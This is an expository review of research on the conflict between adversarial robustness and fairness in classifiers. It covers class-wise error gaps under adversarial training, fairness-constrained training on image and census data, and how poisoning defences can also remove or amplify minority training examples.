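Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. After a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, they wrote down their questions and methods before running the main experiments, which makes selective reporting less likely. They first compared ordinarily trained models on six image collections. Different network designs mostly had trouble with the same classes, and changing the training settings made almost no difference. This suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in the images.

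They also found that adversarial training widened the differences between classes on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 92.9% with ordinary training to 78.9% with adversarial training, while accuracy on the worst class fell from about 84% to about 49%. The gap between the two grew from about 9 points to about 30.

Benz and colleagues attribute the weakness of some classes to their resemblance to others. Cats, for example, look like dogs, and the model often confuses the two. In a dataset with 100 classes, most confusions were also between similar classes. The weakest class also depended on how the image was altered. Cats were the most vulnerable to deliberate attack, but dogs were the weakest class under most natural corruptions, such as frost. Testing a model on natural corruptions may therefore not reveal which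 class is most vulnerable to attack.

### A worked example

A simple mathematical model shows how the defence can shift errors from one class to another. Xu and colleagues analysed it, as did Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each case has a single measurement. In the easy class, the measurements follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. In the hard class, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the cases are more spread out. A classifier assigns a case to the hard class if its measurement is above a threshold, and an attacker can shift any measurement by up to 1.

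A developer could choose the threshold in three ways. The fair threshold gives both classes the same error rate on unaltered cases. The ordinary threshold minimises average error on unaltered cases, and the robust threshold minimises average error under attack.

| | Fair | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.67 | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| Error on easy class, unaltered | 9.1% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
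| Error on hard class, unaltered | 9.1% | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Average error, unaltered | 9.1% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Error on easy class, attacked | 36.9% | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Error on hard class, attacked | 20.2% | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average error, attacked | 28.6% | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The fair threshold, −0.67, lies 1.33 standard deviations from each class's mean, so the error rates match. Moving it slightly to the right corrects some errors in the easy class and adds some in the hard class. The number of each depends on how densely that class's cases are packed around the threshold. The easy class is twice as dense there because the hard class is twice as spread out, so a small move to the right removes two errors for each one it adds. Average error keeps falling until the two densities are equal, at −0.34.

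An attacker pushes easy cases up by 1 and hard cases down by 1, so protecting the model amounts to separating two classes with means of −1 and 1. The shift brings more cases of both classes close to the threshold, but it affects the easy class more because 1 is a full standard deviation for that class and only half of one for the hard class. At −0.34, the density of the easy class roughly triples, while that of the hard class rises by less than 60%. Moving the threshold further right therefore removes, at first, about two easy-class errors for each hard-class error it adds. This gain shrinks to zero at 0.24, where the two densities are equal.

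On unaltered cases, going from the ordinary to the robust threshold raises average error by only 1.6 points, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 points to 18. Lower overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the wider gap. Under attack, the hard class's error rate also rises, from 25.1% to 35.2%. The defence lowers average error under attack by reducing errors on the easy class while increasing them on the hard class.

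Xu and colleagues proved that robust training moves errors in this direction whenever the two classes have unequal spreads. Their proof covers any number of measurements, but only linear classifiers and attacks too weak to push the class means past each other. The CIFAR-10 results only partly match the theorem. It predicts fewer errors on unaltered cases in the easy class, but the error rates on cars and ships rose. Cats also gained some protection, unlike the hard class in this example. The theorem gives a reason for the unequal effect, but real networks also lose accuracy for other reasons.

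Defending against larger alterations should widen the gap between the error rates. If the attacker in the example could shift measurements by only 0.5, the robust threshold would be −0.08, and the error rates on unaltered cases would be 2.8% and 14.9%, a gap of about 12 points instead of 18. Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, similarly found that training neural networks against larger alterations increased the differences between classes in accuracy under attack.

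### Why equal errors can make attacks easier

Making errors more equal can also make a model more vulnerable to altered inputs. In the example, replacing the ordinary threshold with the fair one raises average error under attack from 25.3% to 28.6%. The fair threshold lies in a denser part of the easy class, so more correctly classified cases are close enough to it for an attacker to change the answer. These make up 19.5% of all cases, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary threshold and 12.9% for the robust one.

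Error rates that are equal on unaltered cases also become unequal under attack. With the fair threshold, the attacker causes errors in 36.9% of easy cases and 20.2% of hard ones. An audit that used only unaltered data would miss this difference.

Tran and colleagues proved that the three thresholds always fall in this order in the two-class model, provided the attack and the difference in spread stay within certain limits. They also proved that the fair threshold has the smallest average distance to the cases of any threshold between the two means. They regard this distance as central to the conflict, but it is only a rough guide. In the example, the average distance is 2.13 for the fair threshold and 2.14 for the ordinary one, yet the error rates under attack differ by more than 3 points. The error rate under attack depends on how many cases lie within the attacker's reach, and an average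 that includes very distant cases can hide a change in that number.

To test the idea on neural networks, Tran and colleagues added a fairness penalty to ordinary training:

average loss + λ × (sum over groups of |group's loss − average loss|).

A larger λ pushes the groups' losses closer together. The researchers tested this on two standard image collections and on UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs of faces. For the faces, the networks had to identify either a person's ethnicity, from five categories, or their age, from nine. As λ increased, error rates became more equal, but average error rose. Inputs also ended up much closer to the decision boundary, which is a complex model's equivalent of the threshold.

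They estimated that distance from the difference between the network's two highest output probabilities. This difference measures confidence, and a confident answer can still be easy to overturn, so the direct tests are more convincing. When the researchers attacked the ethnicity models, they overturned correct answers more often in the models trained with the penalty, by up to 9%. They found the same tendency with other networks, other attacks and another fairness method. The increase is modest, and training methods that Tran and Xu's teams propose can reduce the conflict.

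Giving an underrepresented group more influence in training to make a model fairer can also make that group more susceptible to attack, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). The worked example cannot show this effect because its two classes are the same size.

### Do these results apply to groups of people?

Most of this evidence concerns classes of image, which are not the same as social groups. In the two-class model, the group is the answer the system has to give. In Tran and colleagues' experiments with faces, a person's ethnicity or age was also both the group and the correct label. "Fairness" there meant recognising each category equally well.

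For a sepsis alarm, the two classes would be patients with and without sepsis. Their error rates would be equal if the share of septic patients the alarm missed matched the share of other patients it wrongly flagged. That balance is a choice of operating point, unrelated to whether the alarm treats men and women alike. If septic patients' records vary more than other patients' records, which seems plausible, the theory suggests that adversarial training could increase missed cases. This would make the alarm less reliable for septic patients of both sexes. It would also be less fair between the sexes if, for example, septic women's records lay closer to the decision boundary than septic men's, so that women accounted for more of the additional misses.

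Two equally accurate models can leave different people exposed to attack. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in *Fairness Through Robustness*, which illustrates them with two classifiers that make no errors on unaltered data. An attacker can change the first classifier's answer for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another, and the second classifier's answer for 30% of each.

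The researchers tested networks that estimated age from photographs in UTKFace, so race and gender were not what the networks were predicting. In every network, images of Black people were closer to a decision boundary than other images, and images of Asian people were further away. For some other groups, the size or direction of the difference depended on the network. A simpler model, for which the researchers could calculate the distances exactly, showed a disadvantage for Black people but not for women. On a second set of face images, the same type of model showed a slight disadvantage for women.

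Nanda and colleagues had to estimate the distances for neural networks. When they checked their methods on the simpler model, attack-based estimates gave the correct direction for 125 of 151 groups and classes, and estimates based on randomised smoothing did so for 101. A difference that appears in every network is therefore much more credible than one that appears in only one. Some of the differences came from earlier training. After one pass through the face data, networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed them, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none.

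This study shows that some groups of people may be easier for an attacker to target than others. It does not show that adversarial training makes the difference worse, because it used only networks with ordinary training.

The most direct evidence on that question comes from a 2021 study by Korn Sooksatra and Pablo Rivas. They used Adult, a standard dataset drawn from US census records, in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) summarises the study as finding that adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

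Rivas and Frank ran their own experiments on 45,222 records from Adult. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network, each on three random splits of the data. They left sex out of the models' inputs but compared the results for men and women. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average rate was for men than for women.

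| | Logistic regression, ordinary training | Logistic regression, adversarial training | Neural network, ordinary training | Neural network, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of high income, unaltered data | 19.0 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| Predictions of high income, attacked data | 23.9 | 19.2 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| True positive rate, unaltered data | 12.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
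| True positive rate, attacked data | 14.0 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 |

Adversarial training did not worsen demographic parity on unaltered data, and it helped under attack. The attack widened the parity gap by about 5 points in the ordinary models and by less than 1 point in the protected ones. However, adversarial training increased the equal-opportunity gap between men and women in every comparison. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the models were more likely to classify men correctly than women, and this difference was larger in the protected models.

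The two measures can move separately because the parity gap has three components. Rivas and Frank show that it equals

p₀ × (TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − p₀) × (FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁),

where 0 stands for men, 1 stands for women, and p is the share of each group with high incomes. In the logistic regression on unaltered data, the first component grew while the total fell slightly, so the other two components together must have shrunk. A developer who monitored only the parity gap would have seen a small improvement.

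The evidence for harm is weak. The gap in true positive rates had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across the three splits, about as large as the biggest increase in the gap. But the experiment may have understated the effect, because the alterations used in training were limited to 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the limit used in the tests. In theory, a stronger defence would shift more errors. Results from Adult and the image collections can't show what would happen with hospital records.

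*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) provides a theory in which the group and the answer are separate. Each case has a core feature, which always indicates the correct answer, and a shortcut, which matches the answer in most training cases. The antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model were a similar shortcut. The people at risk are the minority for whom the shortcut is wrong.

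Adversarial training can increase or reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gives a signal of strength 2 and the core feature a signal of strength 1, with equal noise. An attacker who weakens each by 0.5 leaves strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, so the shortcut goes from twice as strong as the core feature to three times as strong. A model trained on the altered data therefore relies on the shortcut more and makes more errors on the minority. If the core feature is stronger, the same attack has the opposite effect.

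How often the shortcut holds also matters. A shortcut that is often wrong gives a weak signal on average, and an alteration of fixed size removes much of that signal. Wang and colleagues found that when the shortcut was only moderately reliable, defending against attacks that could change every feature by the same amount often produced models that served the minority better. When the shortcut was nearly always right, this benefit remained only if the core feature was easy enough to learn. They confirmed these patterns on synthetic data, including with standard adversarial training. If the theory holds for real records, the same defence could help a minority at one hospital and harm a similar minority at another, depending on how closely the shortcut tracks the disease at each.

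## Can one model be trained to be both attack-resistant and fair?

One model can be trained to be both attack-resistant and fair, to a degree. On standard image collections, several training methods make the worst-served class much harder to attack with little loss in average performance. Large differences between classes remain, and few experiments have compared results across groups of people. Most of the methods give the worst-served classes or groups more influence over training.

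### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

min over f of max over g of E_g[ L(f(x), y) ],

where E_g is the average over training examples from group g. The developer must know which group each training example belongs to, but the finished model does not need this information.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested group DRO on problems where a model can rely on shortcuts. The Waterbirds task was to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The CelebA task was to recognise celebrities' hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

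| Accuracy on new images | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 97.4% | 93.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, average | 94.8% | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| CelebA, worst group | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |

Group DRO alone did not improve accuracy for the worst group in CelebA because the network was large enough to classify every training image correctly. Once the training loss is near zero for every group, group DRO has no higher-loss group to prioritise, and the errors appear only on new images. Stopping training early prevents a perfect fit, so some training errors remain, and group DRO focuses training on reducing them in the worst-off group. Stopping early without group DRO cut worst-group accuracy to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA.

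Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, offers no defence against attack. Tran and colleagues found that methods of this kind moved inputs closer to the decision boundary, as their fairness penalty did. A developer who wants both fairness and attack resistance can train the model to minimise the worst group's loss after an attack. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) does this, treating each class as a group.

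### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues designed Fair Robust Learning (FRL) around two kinds of error. A model under attack may misclassify the unaltered image (natural error), or classify it correctly but so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can change the answer (boundary error). The two add up to the error rate under attack, which was 56.4% for their adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 (15.5% natural and 40.9% boundary).

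FRL minimises this total on the condition that no class exceeds the average natural or boundary error by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. It works as follows:

1. Start with an adversarially trained model.
2. Measure each class's natural and boundary errors on images held back from training.
3. Where a class exceeds the tolerance, increase the weight of that type of error in proportion to the excess.
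4. Train the model further with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

Reweighting reduces natural error well, but it has trouble with boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary errors of deer images up to 4.5 times the normal weight, the boundary error fell but the natural error rose. They therefore added a second tool, remargining, which trains a weak class against larger alterations:

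new ε_i = ε_i × exp(α × (boundary error of class i − tolerance)),

where ε_i is the limit on alterations for class i and α sets the speed of adjustment. For deer, a larger limit reduced the boundary error without raising the natural error. The researchers capped it at 16 colour levels, twice the 8 available to the attacker in the tests.

| Error rate | Adversarial training | FRL, reweighting only | FRL, reweighting and remargining |
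|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered, average | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered, worst class | 33.8% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked, average | 56.4% | 57.6% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked, worst class | 82.7% | 73.3% | 69.5% |
| House numbers, unaltered, average | 9.4% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| House numbers, unaltered, worst class | 19.8% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| House numbers, attacked, average | 46.4% | 46.1% | 43.9% |
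| House numbers, attacked, worst class | 73.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

On the house-number images, all four error rates fell, so standard adversarial training had been worse than necessary on every measure. On CIFAR-10, the full method lowered average accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points and still misclassified more than two-thirds of attacked images in the worst class.

### A bounded loss

Tran and colleagues' remedy is to change the loss function. Their fairness penalty equalises the groups' losses, but standard losses keep growing as a wrong answer gets further from the boundary. With the usual logarithmic loss, a case 10 units on the wrong side has a loss of about 10, compared with about 1 for a case half a unit on the wrong side. A few extreme cases can therefore dominate a group's loss, and the penalty then moves the boundary a long way to reduce that loss.

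They replace the standard loss with the ramp loss,

min(1, max(0, 1 − y × f(x))),

where y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the model's score. Both of those mistakes now have a loss of 1. With the ramp loss, models trained for fairness made fewer errors under attack than models trained with unbounded losses. Tran and colleagues present this as a way to ease the conflict, which they consider unavoidable. The ramp loss would not remove the conflict in the three-threshold example, which already counts errors rather than losses.

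One experiment combined a fairness penalty with adversarial training, using photographs of faces. Training against larger alterations made the networks more resistant to attack at every fairness setting tested, but considerably increased errors on unaltered photographs. A stronger fairness penalty moved inputs back towards the decision boundary, where smaller alterations can change the network's output.

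### Later methods for image classes

Researchers have since proposed many ways to treat classes differently during adversarial training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with a new method, ABSLD. CFA adjusts the training attack for each class, while DAFA changes both weights and attack limits to shift protection between similar classes. BAT also considers which wrong class an attack tends to produce. Fair-ARD trains a small network to imitate a larger, attack-resistant one and gives vulnerable classes more weight.

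ABSLD also uses a large "teacher" network, but it adjusts the teacher's labels. The teacher might label an image 70% cat and 20% dog, and the small network learns to reproduce those probabilities. If the small network does badly on cats, ABSLD sharpens the cat labels, moving them closer to 100%, which makes the network learn that class more intensively. It softens the labels for easy classes.

In a simpler experiment, Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training without a teacher. They first softened all labels equally, then softened those of hard classes less and those of easy classes more. For the two hardest classes, accuracy under attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed.

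The next table gives the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, tested with a stronger set of attacks than Xu and colleagues used. RSLAD is a teacher-based method with no fairness component.

| Method | Unaltered, average | Unaltered, worst class | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| FRL | 82.3% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
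| BAT | 86.7% | 72.3% | 48.2% | 20.7% |
| CFA | 78.6% | 63.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| WAT | 81.1% | 69.4% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| DAFA | 82.1% | 67.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| Fair-ARD | 83.8% | 69.4% | 48.0% | 25.1% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

The most informative comparison is between RSLAD and ABSLD, because ABSLD builds on RSLAD by adjusting the labels. The adjustment lowered accuracy under attack by 1 point on average but raised it by 5.5 points for the worst class. That is a good trade-off, although the researchers were testing their own method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ABSLD's accuracy under attack was only 5.6% for the worst tenth of classes, compared with 3.7% for RSLAD. *GF-Score* (2026), a tool for auditing the robustness of each class without retraining, lists several newer methods.

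### A fairness budget for groups of people

Rivas and Frank tested joint training on a difference between men and women, using the Adult income data. Their method minimises the loss under attack, subject to a fairness budget τ:

(average predicted probability for men − average predicted probability for women)² ≤ τ.

A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. After each pass through the training data, the procedure attacks the records again, measures the difference, and raises the penalty if the difference exceeds what the budget allows. The budget limits the difference in predicted probabilities, so it does not guarantee any particular gap in the final yes-or-no decisions.

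Adversarial training alone removed 86% to 90% of the growth that the attack caused in the parity gap, but barely changed the gap on unaltered data. The table shows the effect of adding a budget of 0.015. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on people with high incomes and the accuracy on everyone else. The gaps are men's rates minus women's, in percentage points.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with budget |
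|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, attacked | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Parity gap, unaltered | 19.0 | 18.5 | 9.1 |
| True positive rate gap, unaltered | 12.2 | 17.3 | −3.0 |
| **Neural network** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered | 78.3% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, attacked | 62.8% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
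| Parity gap, unaltered | 18.6 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| True positive rate gap, unaltered | 8.0 | 8.7 | −8.7 |

The budget roughly halved the parity gap and lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with adversarial training alone. Under attack, both models remained more accurate than the undefended ones. Without an attack, the two protections together would lower balanced accuracy by about 7 points for the logistic regression and 4 for the neural network.

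The budget did not make correct answers easier to overturn. The attacker overturned 1.9% of them in the logistic regression and 3.0% in the neural network, compared with 2.4% and 3.3% without the budget. Tran and colleagues found the opposite for faces, but they used a different fairness measure and did not include adversarial training in that comparison.

Tighter budgets had much larger drawbacks. With τ at 0.005, the logistic regression's parity gap under attack almost vanished, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, below the undefended model's 64.1%. The true positive rate also became higher for women than for men, by 19.9 points in the logistic regression and 22.5 points in the neural network.

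This reversal had already begun at the middle budget. Among people with high incomes, the share that the logistic regression identified fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women. This turned a 17.3-point gap in men's favour into a 3-point gap in women's favour. Most of the gain in parity came from the model predicting high income less often for men, whose rate fell by 8.4 points, while the rate for women rose by only about 1 point.

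The identity that splits the parity gap into three components explains why parity cannot guarantee equal opportunity. When the parity gap is zero,

p₀ × (TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − p₀) × (FPR₀ − FPR₁) = −(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁),

where 0 stands for men and 1 for women. More men than women in the data have high incomes, and any useful model has a higher true positive rate than false positive rate, so the right-hand side is negative. Men must then have a lower true positive rate, a lower false positive rate, or both. Parity does not determine which.

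Even if men and women were equally likely to have high incomes, parity would not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose half of each group has a high income, and a model is right about every man and wrong about every woman. It still predicts a high income for half of each group, which is perfect parity.

Rivas and Frank used one old dataset, three random splits and an attack restricted to six numerical fields. Near the reversal, the variation between splits was larger than the average gap, so the results do not show which budget would give equal true positive rates. They also did not train a model for fairness alone, so the results cannot show whether adversarial training makes fairness harder to achieve.

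### A study of Parkinson's disease

Evidence from medicine is much weaker. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using records from about 1,080 participants. The study adjusted the training data to reduce differences by race, age and sex, and simulated two attacks. One attack reversed 5% of the training labels, and the other added a feature that matched a sensitive attribute 90% of the time. The study concluded that the attacks reduced a decision tree's accuracy by about 10 points and a random forest's by more than 20, and made both models less fair.

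Their tables do not support this conclusion. The columns are labelled as models without and with the fairness adjustment, but the text describes them as results before and after an attack. If the headings are right, most of the tree's apparent loss came from the fairness adjustment. Across the separate tables for race, reversing the labels reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 81.5% without the adjustment and from 74.6% to 71.1% with it.

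Other figures are inconsistent too. Recall and true positive rate are two names for the same quantity, but the tables give about 70% for one and 5% for the other for the same decision tree. The text also describes a change in the parity gap from −0.46 to −0.105 as a loss of fairness, although the gap moved closer to zero. The study gives full results for each attack on only one of the two models, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the model or the attack.

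Even if its tables were consistent, the study would not show whether one model can be both attack-resistant and fair, because neither the tree nor the forest had a defence against attack. In a separate, more coherent test on a small neural network, a fairness method reduced the parity gap by race from 9.4 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, but the test did not involve an attack.

### Is the conflict inherent?

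Part of the conflict between attack resistance and fairness is unavoidable for a given set of measurements. In the three-threshold example, the developer already knows the distributions exactly, so more data would not help. But the conflict shrinks when the measurements separate the classes better. If the two classes were twice as far apart, robust training would leave a gap in error rates of 0.8 points on unaltered cases, instead of 18. Better measurements might therefore help more than a better training method.

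Scarce data adds to the problem. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' models, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1 point lower for the largest group. But scarcity cannot explain the gaps on CIFAR-10, because its classes are equal in size.

Small models and basic training methods probably account for some of the disparity. RSLAD, in which a small network learns from a much larger one, raised worst-class accuracy under attack from 16.8% to 25.5% without any fairness component. Average accuracy also rose, so the gap between the average and the worst class shrank only from about 30 points to 26. The networks in these comparisons are very small by current standards, and much larger ones could behave differently.

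Learned shortcuts can make attack resistance and fairness conflict even with unlimited data. Wang and colleagues analysed the best possible linear classifier for a known distribution, so the harm to minorities in their theory does not come from having too few records. More records from the same source would contain the same shortcut, so records in which the shortcut fails are more useful. A small number of these may be enough. With 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 60% to 86%, though the developers had to know about the shortcut in advance to define the groups.

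### Would a causal model remove the conflict?

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conflicts have a common source. Fairness requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when a protected attribute changes. Robustness, as the paper defines it, requires performance to hold when the environment changes, for example at a new hospital. Training for accuracy rewards any useful correlation, including those that break under such changes. But a developer who suppresses every correlation with age also discards real medical information. The paper proposes using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to block only the unfair or unstable paths of influence.

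One illustration uses synthetic data on hospital readmission. Age affects readmission legitimately through laboratory results, and unfairly through insurance type and a direct effect. Each hospital's recording system also leaves artefacts that predict readmission there but not elsewhere. A model penalised for any dependence on age lost accuracy and did no better at an unseen hospital. A model that used the causal graph to drop the unfair and unstable variables scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that used only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, did best at the unseen hospital.

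Binkyte and colleagues generated their data from a causal graph and then gave that graph to the model. The model dropped insurance type, and the fairness score measured how little its predictions depended on insurance type, so the fairness result was close to guaranteed. The researchers call the simulation a proof of concept and leave open how far it generalises.

In practice, hospitals don't know the correct causal graph, and using a wrong one can block the wrong routes. Binkyte and colleagues discuss several such objections. Locatello and colleagues showed that one cannot identify the separate factors behind observational data without further assumptions. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a prominent method for finding stable predictors fails when the training data cover too few environments. If every hospital shares the same bias, a model can mistake it for a stable cause. Other critics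 consider causal methods impractical and expect larger models to bring more progress. Binkyte and colleagues reply that even partial causal knowledge can help, which is plausible but needs testing on real records.

Their title also overstates their argument, since they accept that some conflicts cannot be resolved and that others are disagreements about values. For example, no dataset can settle whether insurance type is an unfair basis for a prediction. The causal model also keeps the route through laboratory results, so it could still flag older patients more often and fail demographic parity, while satisfying a different definition of fairness.

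A causal graph does not prevent tampering either. A causal model keeps laboratory results as inputs because they carry real information about disease, but someone can still falsify them. If a model relies on fewer inputs, an attacker who controls one of them could even have more influence over its output.

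## Why do defences against corrupted training data also remove minority data?

A developer who suspects poisoning seldom knows which training examples are false, so a filter has to look for examples that seem out of place. Rare but correctly labelled examples seem out of place too. Training lowers the average loss, so a model first learns the patterns that fit most of the data, and its loss stays high on examples that contradict them. If most waterbirds in the data are photographed on water, these examples include both a land bird that an attacker has labelled as a waterbird and a genuine waterbird photographed on land.

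Poisoning defences often delete examples that are hard to learn or far from the rest of the data. They risk deleting minority data because minority examples can have the same traits. Methods that help minorities without group labels instead give such examples more weight, which risks strengthening an attack.

### Amplifying the poison

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both risks on Waterbirds and CelebA, the bird and hair-colour tasks that Sagawa and colleagues used to test group DRO. Group DRO requires a group label for each example, so the study used two methods that infer the groups instead. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second in which each image the first misclassified counts 50 or 100 times. GEORGE clusters the images in each class by how similarly a model represents them, then applies group DRO to the clusters.

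The researchers poisoned 1% or 2% of the training data with three kinds of attack. One planted a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify any image that contains a trigger pattern. Another lowered accuracy on a chosen group, and the third targeted a few specific images. The table shows how many images each method selected for amplification under the backdoor attack.

| | Poisoned images | Smallest real group | Majority groups |
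|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| JTT, CelebA | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

The other attacks gave similar results. Both methods found the smallest group, as intended, but they found the poison slightly more often.

To measure the consequences, the researchers compared each method with a version in which they removed the poisoned images from the amplified set by hand but left them in the training data at normal weight. On CelebA, the backdoor's success rate on test images rose from 0.3% in that version to 97.7% when standard JTT amplified the poison. The effect was smaller on Waterbirds, where success rose from 0.5% to 20.4% with JTT and from 0.4% to 15.8% with GEORGE. For the attack on particular images, success rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, but that is a difference of only one image across five targets and three runs, so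 it shows very little.

The amount of poisoned data matters a great deal. The next table shows the results of the attack on a chosen group in CelebA. Attack success is the relative fall in that group's accuracy.

| Poisoned share of training data | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, JTT | 6.3% | 14.1% | 46.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | 41.1% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
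| Worst-group accuracy, JTT | 83.3% | 77.9% | 48.2% |

When little of the training data was poisoned, JTT nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, and the attack removed only a small part of the gain. When 2% was poisoned, the gain almost disappeared. The attack barely affected ordinary training at any of these levels, so its success depended on JTT, the method meant to protect the minority.

### Deleting the minority

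The defence in the study, EPIc, compares the directions in which training images would push the model's parameters. Common images push in similar directions, and EPIc repeatedly finds and deletes the images whose directions are isolated. It removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it also removed the smallest group of real images at a similar rate.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared standard EPIc with a version they modified to keep all minority images. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with standard EPIc and 54.8% with the modified version. Overall accuracy was almost the same (94.0% and 93.9%), so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the difference. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower with standard EPIc.

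The 14-point loss on CelebA comes from a sample with only about 140 blond men. The loss shrank to 9 points with a fifth of the dataset, 4 points with half and 2 points with all of it, and the 2-point loss is within the variation between runs. The loss shrank mostly because the protected version got worse as the dataset grew, falling from 54.8% to 45.9%, while standard EPIc improved by only 3 points. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that more data solves the problem.

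### Why a threshold on loss cannot separate them

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a loss threshold cannot pick out a minority without picking out poison. Suppose a model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in the group it has learned best. If an attacker reverses the labels on examples from that group, the false labels get an average probability of 5%. A minority group whose correct label gets 20% is hard to learn, but the poison is harder still. In general, if p_max is the average for the best-learned group and p_g the average for the minority, the poison gets 1 − p_max and looks harder whenever

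p_g > 1 − p_max.

A method that amplifies everything above some level of loss will then tend to amplify the poison along with the minority.

Averages alone say little about individual examples, so the theorem adds two assumptions: that the probabilities vary equally in both sets, and that they are independent. Let μ_c be the minority's average and μ_p the poison's. A random poisoned example then has a higher loss than a random minority example with probability above 1 − ε if the standard deviation is at most

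√(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2.

With averages of 20% and 5%, a 90% guarantee requires a standard deviation of at most 1.7 percentage points. Real photographs probably vary much more than that, so the theorem covers a narrow case. It also doesn't rule out deleting the hardest examples and amplifying the next hardest, which a developer could do if poison reliably had the highest loss of all.

An experiment on Waterbirds combined the two approaches. EPIc flagged suspected poison, and JTT amplified the images that its first model misclassified, except those EPIc had flagged. If EPIc had flagged only poison, the combination would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and attack success below 1%. With the real EPIc, getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. When EPIc was stopped earlier, it flagged fewer minority images but also missed more poison,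 which JTT then amplified. Poisoned and minority images overlapped too much for either method to correct the other's mistakes.

### Filters with more information

Difficulty is also an unreliable sign of poison. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that models learn some backdoors more slowly than clean images and others faster. Their defence tracks each image's loss during training, compares the curve with those of 250 trusted images, and discards the 40% of the data that differ most. Against several simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut average attack success to 8.0%, compared with 64.5% for other defences.

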